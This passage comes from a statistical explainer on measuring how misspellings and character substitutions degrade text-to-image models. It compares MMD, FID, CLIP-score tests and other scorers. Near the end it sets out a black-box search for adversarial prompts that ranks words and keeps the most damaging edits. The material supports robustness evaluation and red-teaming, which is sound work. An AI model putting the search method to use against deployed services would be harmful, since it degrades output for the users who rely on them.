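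Six images, three from each prompt, can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a one-sided comparison of scores can reach a p-value of 0.05. MMD cannot, because it stays the same when the two groups are swapped. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) notes that this halves the number of distinct results for two-sided statistics with equal groups. Only ten remain, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, which is too large to be significant at the 5% level. With four images from each prompt, the minimum is 1/35, or about 0.03.

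With 15 images from each prompt there are about 78 million distinct divisions, so the evaluator tries a random selection. If b of m random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1)

Many programs computed b/m instead, which Phipson and Smyth show to be wrong. It can equal zero, but the true p-value can't, because the real division is itself one of the possible divisions. The error does most harm when someone runs many tests. If someone tested 1,000 harmless misspellings with 99 random divisions each, about ten would get a p-value of exactly zero, and they would still look significant after any correction for multiple testing.

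Shuffling images freely between the two sets is valid only if the images are independent. If the evaluator uses the same list of seeds for both prompts, the images come in pairs, and a valid shuffle can only swap the two images within a pair. Five pairs then give 16 distinct results and a minimum p-value of 0.0625, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

### The KL objective, with CLIP in place of image probabilities

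Gao and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It takes the images that the altered prompt produces and asks how much more probable they are under that prompt than under the original one:

KL = E[log p(Y′ | x′) − log p(Y′ | x)]

MMD needs only samples, but KL needs the probability density of each image under both prompts, and a diffusion model does not supply these in any practical way. Gao and colleagues therefore let CLIP stand in for the original prompt's density. They define

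e(y, x) = α · cos(V(y), T(x))

where V and T are the encoders from the CLIP score and α is a constant, and treat e(y, x) as the logarithm of the probability that image y and text x occur together. Up to a constant, the divergence becomes

E[−e(Y′, x)] + E[log p(Y′ | x′)]

The first term is large when the altered prompt's images match the original text poorly, and the evaluator can estimate it by averaging over a few images. The second is large when the altered prompt keeps producing similar images. Estimating it would again require the density of the images, so Gao and colleagues replace log p(Y′ | x′) with log q(Y′) for another distribution q. The average of log q(Y′) never exceeds the average of log p(Y′ | x′), so raising the new expression raises a lower bound on the original.

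They tried two choices of q. Strategy 1 uses CLIP's match with the altered prompt, and maximises the average of

e(y′, x′) − e(y′, x)

The search thus looks for images that fit the misspelt text better than the correct text. However, Gao and colleagues note that x′ also appears in the formula as a text. A misspelling can therefore raise the value by moving its own text embedding towards the images, even if the images hardly change.

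Strategy 2 compares the image with a large collection of common texts, and maximises the average of

log Σ exp(e(y′, c)) − e(y′, x)

where the sum runs over every text c in the collection. The first part depends mostly on the text that fits the image best. Suppose there are 1,000 texts, α is 100, and an image has a cosine of 0.20 with the original prompt. If it also has a cosine of 0.20 with every text in the collection, the value is about 6.9. If one text reaches 0.30, the value is about 10. Strategy 2 therefore rewards clear pictures of something else over pictures of nothing in particular, which brings it close to Du and colleagues' test of whether a classifier picks the wrong category.

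Using CLIP in this way assumes that all images with the same cosine similarity to the original prompt are equally probable under that prompt. This is a strong assumption, although Gao and colleagues call it mild. A cartoon of a red ball would count as just as likely as a photograph with the same similarity, even if the original prompt never produces cartoons. Neither strategy uses the reference images, so both measure how badly the new images fit the text and give little information about how the output distribution changed. In Gao and colleagues' attacks, MMD and a test on CLIP scores worked best overall.

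### Distance from real photographs

The usual measure of quality for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It takes embeddings from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and summarises each set of images by its average vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the components vary together. Treating both sets as normally distributed, it computes

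FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single number per image, this is just the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The covariance term makes the formula sensitive to some changes that the cosine kernel misses. For the sets at ±45 degrees and at 0 and 180 degrees, it gives a distance of 1.

FID still misses differences beyond the average and the covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until their average and covariance matched those of real photographs. A lower FID is supposed to be better, but the adjusted images, which still looked like noise, scored 24.7, while a fresh set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6.

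The 58.6 also shows that FID needs many images, because both sets in that comparison were real photographs from the same collection and the true distance was zero. An Inception embedding has 2,048 components, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them increase the distance. On another collection of photographs, Chen got an FID of 24.3 between two sets of 2,000 real images and 1.99 between two sets of 25,000. With only 15 or 50 images per prompt, FID would measure little except this error.

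Studies of attacks get round the problem by pooling images from many prompts and comparing the pool with real photographs. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50,000 images per evaluation and short and long ImageNet prompts like Du and colleagues'. Their own attack changes three characters and adds three more at the end, chosen to move the prompt's CLIP embedding as far as possible. They compared it with four other attacks:

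| Attack | FID, short prompts | FID, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 17.95 |
| QF-Attack, greedy search | 23.9 | 15.8 |
| QF-Attack, genetic search | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| PGD | 29.7 | 15.9 |
| Auto-Attack | 30.1 | 16.3 |
| CAHS-Attack | 118.9 | 79.3 |

Xia and colleagues interpret a higher FID as more damage. By that measure, all four of the other attacks improved the images from long prompts. This is unlikely to be due to chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how FID varies with the seeds used for training and generation, and they recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Dufour and colleagues used different networks and settings, but the drop from 17.95 to 15.8 is 12%, well above their threshold.

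The likelier explanation is that FID measures how far the images are from real photographs, not how much the attack changed them, and an attack can move images closer to photographs. Scrambling a few words of a long, elaborate prompt, for instance, might produce plainer pictures that look more like ordinary photographs. The table cannot confirm this, but its figures are compatible with a large change. FID is a squared distance, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality. If two sets of images have FIDs of 17.95 and 15.8 from the same photographs, the FID between them can be anywhere from about 0.07 to 67. The CAHS-Attack result is more informative, because a rise from 17.95 to 79.3 means the FID between the altered images and the originals is at least about 22.

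Pooling also hides changes. If misspellings made the model draw spaniels for "sea lion" and sea lions for "spaniel", every user would get the wrong animal, but the pool would contain the same pictures as before, so its FID would not change.

### Replacing FID with MMD on CLIP embeddings

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed replacing FID with CMMD. It computes MMD on CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian kernel, leaving out comparisons of an image with itself, and multiplies the result by 1,000. They tested it on Muse, an image generator that refines images in steps, by comparing the full model with a version that stopped early. Three people judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts, and the full model won 92.5% of the comparisons. The version that stopped early had the better (lower) FID, 18.4 against 21.4, but the full model had the better CMMD, in line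 with the judges' preference.

CMMD avoids the covariance matrix and works with fewer images, but it usually measures distance from real photographs. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* (2026), a study of texture in generated images, applies CMMD to anime pictures and notes that the result is their distance from a set of photographs. An attack evaluation should use the reference images instead of the photographs.

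Jayasumana and colleagues fixed the standard bandwidth, σ, at 10 because changing it hardly affected the overall trends in their comparisons. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* uses the same value with embeddings of length 1, which can never be more than 2 apart. Over such a short range the Gaussian curve is nearly straight, so the kernel again does little more than compare averages. For the two sets in the earlier example, CMMD would be 0.025 after the multiplication by 1,000, about the same as if each set contained only copies of one image and the two images' embeddings pointed 3 degrees apart. Setting σ to the median distance between the images would make the difference much easier to detect.

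CLIP's training also limits the method. According to *M3-Score* (2026), which covers generated radiology images such as X-rays, CLIP was trained on natural images and lacks the knowledge needed to assess fine anatomical detail. An attack that corrupted a generated scan might barely change the scan's CLIP embedding.

MMD and FID also don't show whether the altered prompt produces more or less varied images, because both stay the same when the two sets are swapped. Chen's alternative, ZID, adds a signed measure that compares the similarity within one set to the similarity within the other, and uses a permutation test to get its p-value. An evaluator who uses MMD can get a rough version of this information by reporting the average similarity within each set alongside the distance. Small changes in variety are still hard to detect. In Chen's simulations with 100 dimensions and 100 observations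 in each set, KID, a relative of CMMD, detected less than a quarter of the time that one set had shrunk by 5% to 25%.

### Reporting how large the change is

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because the same question can get a different answer each time. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) introduced distribution-based perturbation analysis, which gives an effect size as well as a p-value. The evaluator collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, turns them into embeddings, and lists the cosine similarities between all pairs of answers to the original prompt. A second list covers all pairs with one answer from each prompt. The effect size ω is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the two lists, which measures how far each distribution is from an even mixture of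 the two and is zero if they are the same.

MMD with a cosine kernel uses only the averages of such lists, while ω uses their full distributions. In the two-dimensional example, similarities within the first set are 1 or 0, and similarities across the sets are 0.71 or −0.71. Both lists average 0.5, so MMD with a cosine kernel detects no difference. But the lists share no values, so ω takes its maximum value.

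However, ω leaves out the similarities within the altered set, so it too can miss a difference between the sets. Suppose the original prompt's embeddings are spread evenly around a circle and the altered prompt always produces the same picture, whose embedding lies on that circle. The angle between two random points on a circle has the same distribution as the angle between a random point and a fixed one, so the two lists would match and ω would be zero, even though the altered prompt had lost all its variety. A third list, for pairs within the altered set, would reveal this.

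The 2024 version obtained its p-value by shuffling the similarities between the lists. In Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, the evaluator instead shuffles the answers and recomputes all the similarities each time. This correction matters because the similarities are not independent. With 15 answers from each prompt, the lists contain 105 and 225 similarities, all computed from the same 30 answers, and one strange answer to the original prompt affects 29 similarities.

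In the 2025 study, GPT-4 answered a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, gave effect sizes (ω) from 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant. "Child" gave 0.27, also not significant, while "comedian" gave 0.32, which was significant. Chance differences alone can produce an ω of 0.2, so a value of that size does not mean that the prompt had a modest effect. Subtracting the average ω of the shuffled data from the observed ω would give a figure closer to zero for a harmless change.

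Most of the method carries over to images. An image encoder replaces the text encoder, and images generated from different random seeds replace repeated answers. Shuffling existing images takes almost no compute compared with generating new ones. The results still depend on the encoder. Rauba and colleagues found that both p-values and effect sizes were sensitive to the choice of embedding, and they stress that a non-significant result means only that no shift was detectable with the chosen similarity measure.

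Their use of control and target changes would also help with images. For medical advice, they changed details that should not affect the answer, such as a patient's name (controls), and details that should, such as cholesterol (targets), then checked how well their test separated the two. For the red ball, a control could be the unaltered prompt with a new set of seeds, the comparison that Shen and colleagues' study lacked. Targets could be "an orange ball" and "a blue ball".

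Targets like these can also help the evaluator interpret the distance. Nobody can say from experience whether an MMD² of 0.05 is large, but people can judge how much it matters when a red ball turns orange. If that change produces an MMD² of 0.05, the evaluator has a basis for choosing the minimum difference Δ. Deciding whether a misspelling shifts the images by more than Δ then requires a confidence interval for the distance. The permutation test is not enough, because shuffling only shows which distances occur when the prompts are equivalent.

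## Comparing images through a single score

Comparing whole embeddings can detect almost any change in the images, but it may require a great many images. Many studies of attacks therefore reduce each image to a single number first. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give the reason that standard two-sample tests work badly on high-dimensional data.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a misspelling shifts the embeddings by one standard deviation in one direction, and that the evaluator has 15 pictures from each prompt. An evaluator who knows the direction can measure the shift along it alone, and a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect it about 85% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the direction has to add up the squared differences over every component of the embedding. With 768 independent components, the shift adds 7.5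 to a total that varies by about 39 through chance. The test detects the shift about 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Real components are correlated, so the actual loss is smaller.

Comparing images through a single score helps only if the evaluator chooses a useful direction along which to score them. A change perpendicular to that direction leaves every score the same, no matter how many images are compared.

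Gao and colleagues write the comparison in a general form:

t̂({score(y′₁), …, score(y′_N)}, {score(y₁), …, score(y_N)})

Here a "score" is any function that turns a picture into one number, which Gao and colleagues call a projector, and t̂ is any two-sample statistic that grows as the two lists become more different. The choice of projector determines what kind of damage counts. If it measures image quality, for example, a search for large values of t̂ will find prompts that produce ugly pictures. They used CLIP's measure of how well the picture matches the original text, as in their KL objective.

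### Scoring both sets against the original prompt

The evaluator generates pictures from both prompts with independent random seeds, scores them all against the original prompt, and tests whether the altered prompt's pictures tend to score lower.

If the evaluator scored the second set against the altered prompt instead, two identical sets of pictures could get different scores because "rde" has a different embedding from "red". Scoring both sets against the original prompt ensures that only the pictures can cause a difference. It also keeps the misspelling out of the scorer's text encoder, which is useful because CLIP encoders handle misspellings badly.

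Abad Rocamora and colleagues scored images this way to test their retrained text encoders, using a different version of CLIP from those inside the image generators. For SDXL, the retrained encoders improved the scores even when the attack could edit only one character.

Zhang and colleagues use a one-sided test. They count the altered prompt as an adversarial example only if its scores are significantly lower, and otherwise count the perturbation as harmless.

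### Three tests on the same scores

The scores below are invented, for eight images generated from the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" and eight from the same prompt with "red" and "sky" misspelled as "rde" and "skky". All sixteen images are scored against the correctly spelled prompt.

| Prompt | CLIP scores (invented) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7, 27.5, 27.9, 28.2, 28.4, 28.8, 29.1, 30.2 | 28.35 | 1.06 |
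| Misspelt | 22.8, 24.4, 25.1, 25.9, 26.9, 27.3, 27.8, 28.6 | 26.10 | 1.93 |

The t-test compares the means. It divides their difference by the amount that the difference would typically vary by chance:

t = (c̄ − c̄′) / √(s²/n + s′²/n′)

where c̄ and c̄′ are the means, s and s′ the standard deviations, and n and n′ the numbers of pictures. Here t is 2.25/0.78, or 2.89, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.007. This version, known as Welch's t-test, allows the two lists to have different spreads. That is a sensible precaution, since typing errors increased the spread of scores in three of Gao and colleagues' four collections of prompts, though their figures cover many prompts at once.

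The t-test is exact or nearly exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. It also works well for other distributions when the lists are long, because averages of many scores are close to normal. It is least reliable for short lists of lopsided scores.

The u-test, or Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the scores. It compares each picture from the original prompt with each picture from the misspelt prompt and counts how often the original scores higher. In the example, this happens in 55 of 64 pairs, or 86%. If the misspelling made no difference, we would expect it in half the pairs, and the probability of a count of 55 or more would be about 0.007.

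The two tests agree here, but a single very bad picture can affect them differently. If the lowest misspelt score were 12.8 instead of 22.8, the u-test would give the same p-value. The t-test's p-value would rise to nearly 0.05, even though the misspelling would look more harmful, because the outlier increases the standard deviation as well as the difference in means.

The u-test is weaker than the t-test when an attack ruins a minority of pictures and leaves the rest unaffected. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a misspelling takes 10 points off one picture in five. A picture from the original prompt would score higher than one from the misspelled prompt in only about 60% of pairs. With 30 pictures from each prompt, t would typically be about 2.2, which is above the threshold for significance. The equivalent statistic for the u-test would be about 1.3, which is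 below it.

One model can have a higher mean score than another without scoring higher on most prompts. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) used VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows the prompt. PixArt-Sigma averaged 87.16 and SDXL 86.01, a significant difference by a t-test, but PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the prompts, and SDXL on 50%.

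In their largest runs, where they kept generating pictures until the distribution of scores settled, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the scores looked normal, then used a t-test if so and a u-test if not. A normality check often misses serious departures in small samples, and in large ones it can reject a distribution for which the t-test would work well. It is safer to choose the test in advance, based on whether rare bad failures or a general decline matters more.

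The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between the two lists in the share of pictures at or below any given score. In the example, seven of the eight misspelt pictures score 27.8 or less but only two of the eight originals do, so the largest gap is 5/8. The usual two-sided p-value is 0.087, which is not significant at the 5% level, and the one-sided p-value of 0.044 is barely significant. The test is less sensitive to a simple decline because it also detects other kinds of change. If a misspelling raised half the scores by three points and lowered the other half by three, the mean would stay the same, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with enough pictures would still detect the change. Gao and colleagues found that the t-test led to more successful attacks than the other tests they tried, but that only shows which statistic best guided their search.

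None of these p-values measures whether the drop is large enough to matter. If the evaluator had set the minimum difference Δ at one point, the t-statistic would be (2.25 − 1)/0.78, or about 1.6, with a p-value of about 0.07. The scores are therefore strong evidence of some drop, but not of a drop of more than one point. The p-values also assume that the evaluator tests the scores only once, after generating all the pictures.

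### Changes that leave the score alone

Suppose that "a photo of a nurse" produces women in half the pictures and men in the rest, and that a misspelled prompt produces only women. All the pictures still show a nurse, so the average score may stay the same. If CLIP associates "nurse" more strongly with one gender, the score will change, but then the result depends on CLIP's bias. A shift towards that gender would raise the scores, so a one-sided test for lower scores would treat it as harmless.

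Counting is a better way to detect such a shift. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* uses counting in a fairness test, separate from its robustness test. It rewrites a stereotype such as "The mover is always a man" as a neutral description, "Many movers were carrying things", and counts how many of the resulting pictures show the stereotyped group. An evaluator could do the same for the original and altered prompts and compare the shares, as with missing objects.

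A loss of variety can be just as hard to detect. If the misspelt prompt produced the same good picture of a red ball for every seed, the average score would hardly change. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test might detect that the scores had bunched together, and MMD on the embeddings would usually detect the change in the images.

The score also changes little with style, as with the cartoons that show everything the prompt asks for. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for using it, since both lists are tied to the text regardless of style and background. That is reasonable only if a successful attack is one that makes the image match the prompt less well.

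The score can rise even when images get obviously worse. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image models, had models edit pictures repeatedly. Over five steps, the average CLIP score rose from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's own scale, while human ratings of quality fell by 44.2% on average. A one-sided test for lower scores would have missed this decline. People were judging quality and not just the match with a text, but a user whose pictures got that much worse would not call the model robust.

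Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the score can also understate how much worse the match has become. On one set of prompts, sound-alike replacements chosen with the score-based test lowered the average from 27.61 to 22.67, and annotators judged 86% of the attacks successful. Replacements chosen with MMD lowered it only to 26.08, less than a third as far, but annotators still judged 80% successful. The annotators rated how well the pictures fitted the original text, which the score is also supposed to measure. The size of the drop was therefore a poor guide to the number of successful attacks, perhaps because a drop of 1.5 points already reflects a mismatch that people notice, or because CLIP missed some of what they saw.

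### Noise in the scorers

Zhang and Wan tested how stable the scorers themselves are. They generated pictures for 1,000 captions with four models and three seeds, then applied CLIPScore, VQAScore and DSGScore. DSGScore breaks the prompt into separate questions, such as whether there is a ball and whether it is red, and has a model answer each one. The average CLIP scores were very close together:

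| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.39 | 26.34 | 26.36 |
| SDXL | 25.93 | 25.81 | 25.85 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 25.78 | 25.71 | 25.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.76 | 25.58 | 25.76 |

With the third seed, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed places under CLIPScore. Two models also changed places under DSGScore, while the VQAScore ranking was the same with every seed. Zhang and Wan conclude that CLIPScore and DSGScore are less trustworthy than VQAScore. They argue that small gaps cannot fully explain the reversals, because PixArt-Sigma's lead over Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seed 3407 (0.13) was larger than SDXL's lead over PixArt-Sigma (0.10), which never reversed. But 0.13 was the largest of the three differences between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the others were 0.02 and −0.01. More worrying, CLIPScore separates the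 best model from the worst by less than 0.8 points, compared with about 14 to 15 for VQAScore.

They also added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change that nobody can see. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures changed as follows:

| Scorer | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| DSGScore | 3.09 | 50.00 |

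For CLIPScore, the average change was about as large as the gap between the best and worst models. This is less serious than it sounds for a test of one misspelling, because both lists contain the same kind of noise. The noise should therefore not make a harmless misspelling look harmful more often than the test allows, although a verdict based on one picture lacks this protection. The noise does widen the scatter, so the evaluator needs more pictures to detect real damage.

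### Agreement with human judges

Newer scorers generally match human judgments much better than CLIPScore does. Some, such as VQAScore, query a vision-language model about the whole prompt, while others query it about one detail at a time. A third group, including the evaluator in *DynEval* (2026), are models fine-tuned on human ratings or on the output of larger models.

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds on three collections of human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if the scorer and the people rank the pictures in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Qwen3.5-27B is the vision-language model that answers the questions.

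| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| VQAScore, original 2024 model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| DSG, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| DEPICT, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ramos and colleagues developed DEPICT themselves, so its place near the top needs independent confirmation. Other studies have already confirmed CLIPScore's weakness. *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025) found a correlation of 0.11 for CLIPScore on prompts that require world knowledge, the lowest of any scorer it compared. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) found a correlation of 0.17 with expert ratings. *KnowVis* (2026) reports a slightly negative correlation for prompts about formal science, where VQAScore's correlation was only 0.04.

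How well a scorer agrees with human ratings depends heavily on the kind of prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 scorers on 2,400 pictures and found no single best one. CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.28 for colours, which matter most to the red-ball prompt, 0.54 for textures and 0.22 for numbers of objects. DA Score, which uses question answering to check whether each object has the right attributes, reached 0.77 for colours. But ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences, did best on shapes and textures, so question-answering scorers are not always best.

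CLIPScore also handles long prompts poorly, because its standard text encoder cuts off anything beyond 77 tokens (words or fragments of words). In *TIT-Score* (2025), a study of long prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ranked second among the tested models by human judgment, third by VQAScore and ninth by CLIPScore.

CLIPScore may detect attacks better than the correlations in the table suggest. Those correlations usually compare pictures made from different prompts, and some texts may get lower CLIP scores than others whatever the picture. An attack evaluation scores both lists against the same text, so this source of error cancels. Testing whether CLIPScore does better here would require measuring the correlation among pictures scored against a single prompt.

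People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any score can correlate with their ratings. For overall ratings of culturally specific prompts, *CulturalFrames* (2025) found a correlation of 0.42 between human raters and 0.31 for the best scorer. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.70. The judge did best at judging whether a picture fitted its prompt. It was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text, so it might miss an attack that fills the background with scraps of lettering. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) cites earlier work in which agreement with people depended heavily on which model did the judging.

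Question-answering scorers can fail in ways that CLIPScore does not. Many of them treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. If the prompt is "a beach with no people" and the question is "Are there people?", a correct picture gets a "no" and loses points. On a test of negated descriptions, a scorer of this kind was right 19% of the time. Ramos and colleagues had the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and scored the agreement between the answers:

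agreement = p_picture(yes) · p_prompt(yes) + p_picture(no) · p_prompt(no)

Two confident answers of "no" now count as a match, and accuracy rose to 88%.

### Replacing CLIP in the test

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the CLIP score is imperfect, but say that earlier work found it "highly correlated with human judgement" and that robustness studies commonly use it. They add that another measure could replace it, because their statistical method does not depend on CLIP. The supplement to the published version, *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, contains the same defence.

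The first argument is weaker now than when it was made. The work cited for it introduced CLIPScore to judge captions written for existing images, and later studies of generated images found much weaker agreement. The argument about replacement is sound as a matter of procedure, since any scorer that returns a number will produce two lists to compare.

These settings may not carry over to a different scorer. Kasaei and colleagues found that CLIP scores cluster in a narrow middle range, while question-answering scores are often close to their maximum of 1. If nearly every original picture scores 0.99, half a standard deviation may be too small a difference for any user to notice, and a t-test on a few such skewed scores is unreliable. A scorer that uses only two or three questions will also produce many ties, which weaken the u-test. An evaluator who changes the scorer should therefore choose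 Δ again in the new units and recalculate the number of pictures. A permutation test that shuffles the pictures and compares average scores would avoid assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

### A robustness percentage from CLIP scores

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* uses only the percentage formula given earlier, without a test. The study reports results for eight models, and the last column of the table below applies the same formula to the average scores in the first two columns.

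| Model | Original score | Perturbed score | Reported robustness | Robustness from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | 94.77 | 98.7 |
| FLUX-1.1-Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | 94.73 | 99.8 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | 94.44 | 99.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | 94.42 | 99.4 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | 94.34 | 99.7 |
| SD-3.5-large | 33.44 | 32.58 | 94.03 | 97.4 |
| SD-3.5-large-turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | 93.48 | 97.9 |
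| Playground-v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | 92.98 | 95.9 |

The study states that a higher score means greater sensitivity to perturbations, but under its formula a higher score means less sensitivity. The study also treats higher scores as better when discussing its results.

The scale is so compressed that values above 90% are less reassuring than they look. Gao and colleagues' typing errors would give 84% robustness. Their most damaging attack by this measure lowered the average score from 24.99 to 18.86, which still gives 75% robustness, although annotators judged the attack successful on 85% of the prompts.

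The reported figures are also three to five points lower than the averages imply. The most likely explanation is that the study applied the formula to each prompt separately and then averaged the results. A rise on one prompt and a fall on another would then both lower the figure instead of cancelling out. DALL-E 3 and CogView-3-Plus lose points this way even though their average scores rose, a rise the study describes as resilience.

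Different seeds would produce such rises and falls even if the perturbations did nothing. If each score comes from one picture and scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores of two pictures from the same prompt would differ by about 1.7 points on average. With scores around 32, a model unaffected by the perturbations would then get about 94.7%, almost exactly what FLUX-1.1-Pro got. Kolors comes first in the reported ranking by 0.04 points, although its average score fell by 0.44 and FLUX-1.1-Pro's fell by only 0.05.

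## Searching for an adversarial prompt and measuring its effect fairly

There are hundreds of ways to misspell a ten-word prompt, and many may be harmless. An evaluator who wants to know how badly a model can fail therefore has to search for a damaging one. Gao and colleagues designed a black-box search, which uses only the model's input prompts and output images, so it also works on a commercial service. They ran it mainly on Stable Diffusion in 2023. They also did a small case study on DALL-E 2, with example images but no success rate.

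### How the search works

Each search uses one of three kinds of edit:

- **Typing errors** delete, insert, replace, swap or repeat a character, add a space, or change a letter's case.
- **Look-alike edits** replace a character with a similar shape, as in "A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky".
- **Sound-alike edits** keep the pronunciation of the word, as in "A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY".

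The search also needs a divergence D, which measures how far a set of images is from the reference images. D can be MMD, one of the two KL strategies, or a two-sample statistic such as t computed from CLIP scores. The search then runs as follows:

1. Delete one word from the prompt, generate images from what is left, and compute D. Do this for every word, and rank the words by the size of D.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, pick one of its characters at random and apply a random edit. Do this five times to get five candidate prompts.
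3. Generate images from each candidate and keep the one with the largest D.
4. Stop if D has passed a threshold set in advance. Otherwise go on to the next word in the ranking, up to a fixed number of steps.

The ranking keeps the search from wasting images on words that hardly matter. Deleting "ball" should change the pictures far more than deleting "a", so the search tries to misspell "ball" first. However, a word's importance only roughly predicts how much harm misspelling it will do. The model may still draw a ball when "ball" becomes "bal", but lose the colour when "red" becomes "rde". The search is also greedy, settling one word before moving to the next, so it can miss two misspellings that do harm only together.

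Gao and colleagues count each batch of images generated from one text as a query. With the t-test on CLIP scores, an attack took 15 to 21 queries on average, depending on the prompts and the kind of edit. The prompts averaged 9 to 12 words, so ranking the words took more than half of the queries. The rest were enough to test six to ten candidate edits, covering one or two words.

The counts for MMD don't fit this description. Subtracting the average prompt length leaves only 2.7 to 4.7 queries, although the first word alone should need five. The software may have stopped as soon as one candidate passed the threshold, or it may have skipped some words in the ranking.

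### Results on Stable Diffusion

Gao and colleagues first compared the choices of D on 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 captions from the SBU Corpus, a collection of captioned photographs. They raised the share of altered words from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and recorded the average CLIP score, with random edits as a baseline.

On the ChatGPT prompts, MMD, the t-test and the second KL strategy worked much better than random edits. For typing errors and look-alike edits, they lowered the score more than twice as fast as random edits when fewer than half the words were altered. The first KL strategy did little better than random. On the SBU captions, the t-test beat MMD, but that comparison favours the t-test because its search minimises nearly the same score that the evaluation reports, whereas MMD does not use the text.

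Random edits to the SBU captions never lowered the score as far as the other methods did, even when every word was altered. The ranking of words doesn't matter when all of them are altered, so the other methods' advantage there must come from choosing among the five candidates for each word. Some of that advantage may be luck if the final scores came from the same images used to make the choice.

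In another experiment, on 20 prompts from each collection, a search that judged each candidate by a single image did worse than one that used the t-test, because a single image often points to the wrong candidate. If one of five candidates lowers the score by one standard deviation and the other four have no effect, the harmful one gets the lowest score only about half the time with one image per candidate. With 15 images per candidate, it has the lowest average about 99% of the time.

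The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of four collections and stopped each attack at a threshold. The two additional collections were DiffusionDB, which contains prompts for image generators, and LAION-COCO, which contains machine-written captions. The last two columns of the table show how often annotators judged the attack successful.

| Prompts | Edit | Original CLIP score | Score after t-test attack | Score after MMD attack | Success, t-test | Success, MMD |
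|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Typing | 27.61 | 23.21 | 24.54 | 84% | 84% |
| | Look-alike | 27.61 | 23.09 | 24.88 | 85% | 84% |
| | Sound-alike | 27.61 | 22.67 | 26.08 | 86% | 80% |
| DiffusionDB | Typing | 29.17 | 22.70 | 24.94 | 77% | 73% |
| | Look-alike | 29.17 | 22.71 | 24.81 | 77% | 74% |
| | Sound-alike | 29.17 | 22.91 | 26.71 | 76% | 70% |
| LAION-COCO | Typing | 27.54 | 21.73 | 23.04 | 80% | 80% |
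| | Look-alike | 27.54 | 21.32 | 23.72 | 82% | 82% |
| | Sound-alike | 27.54 | 21.76 | 25.06 | 79% | 77% |
| SBU | Typing | 24.99 | 19.65 | 21.37 | 84% | 82% |
| | Look-alike | 24.99 | 19.01 | 21.44 | 85% | 82% |
| | Sound-alike | 24.99 | 18.86 | 23.15 | 85% | 80% |

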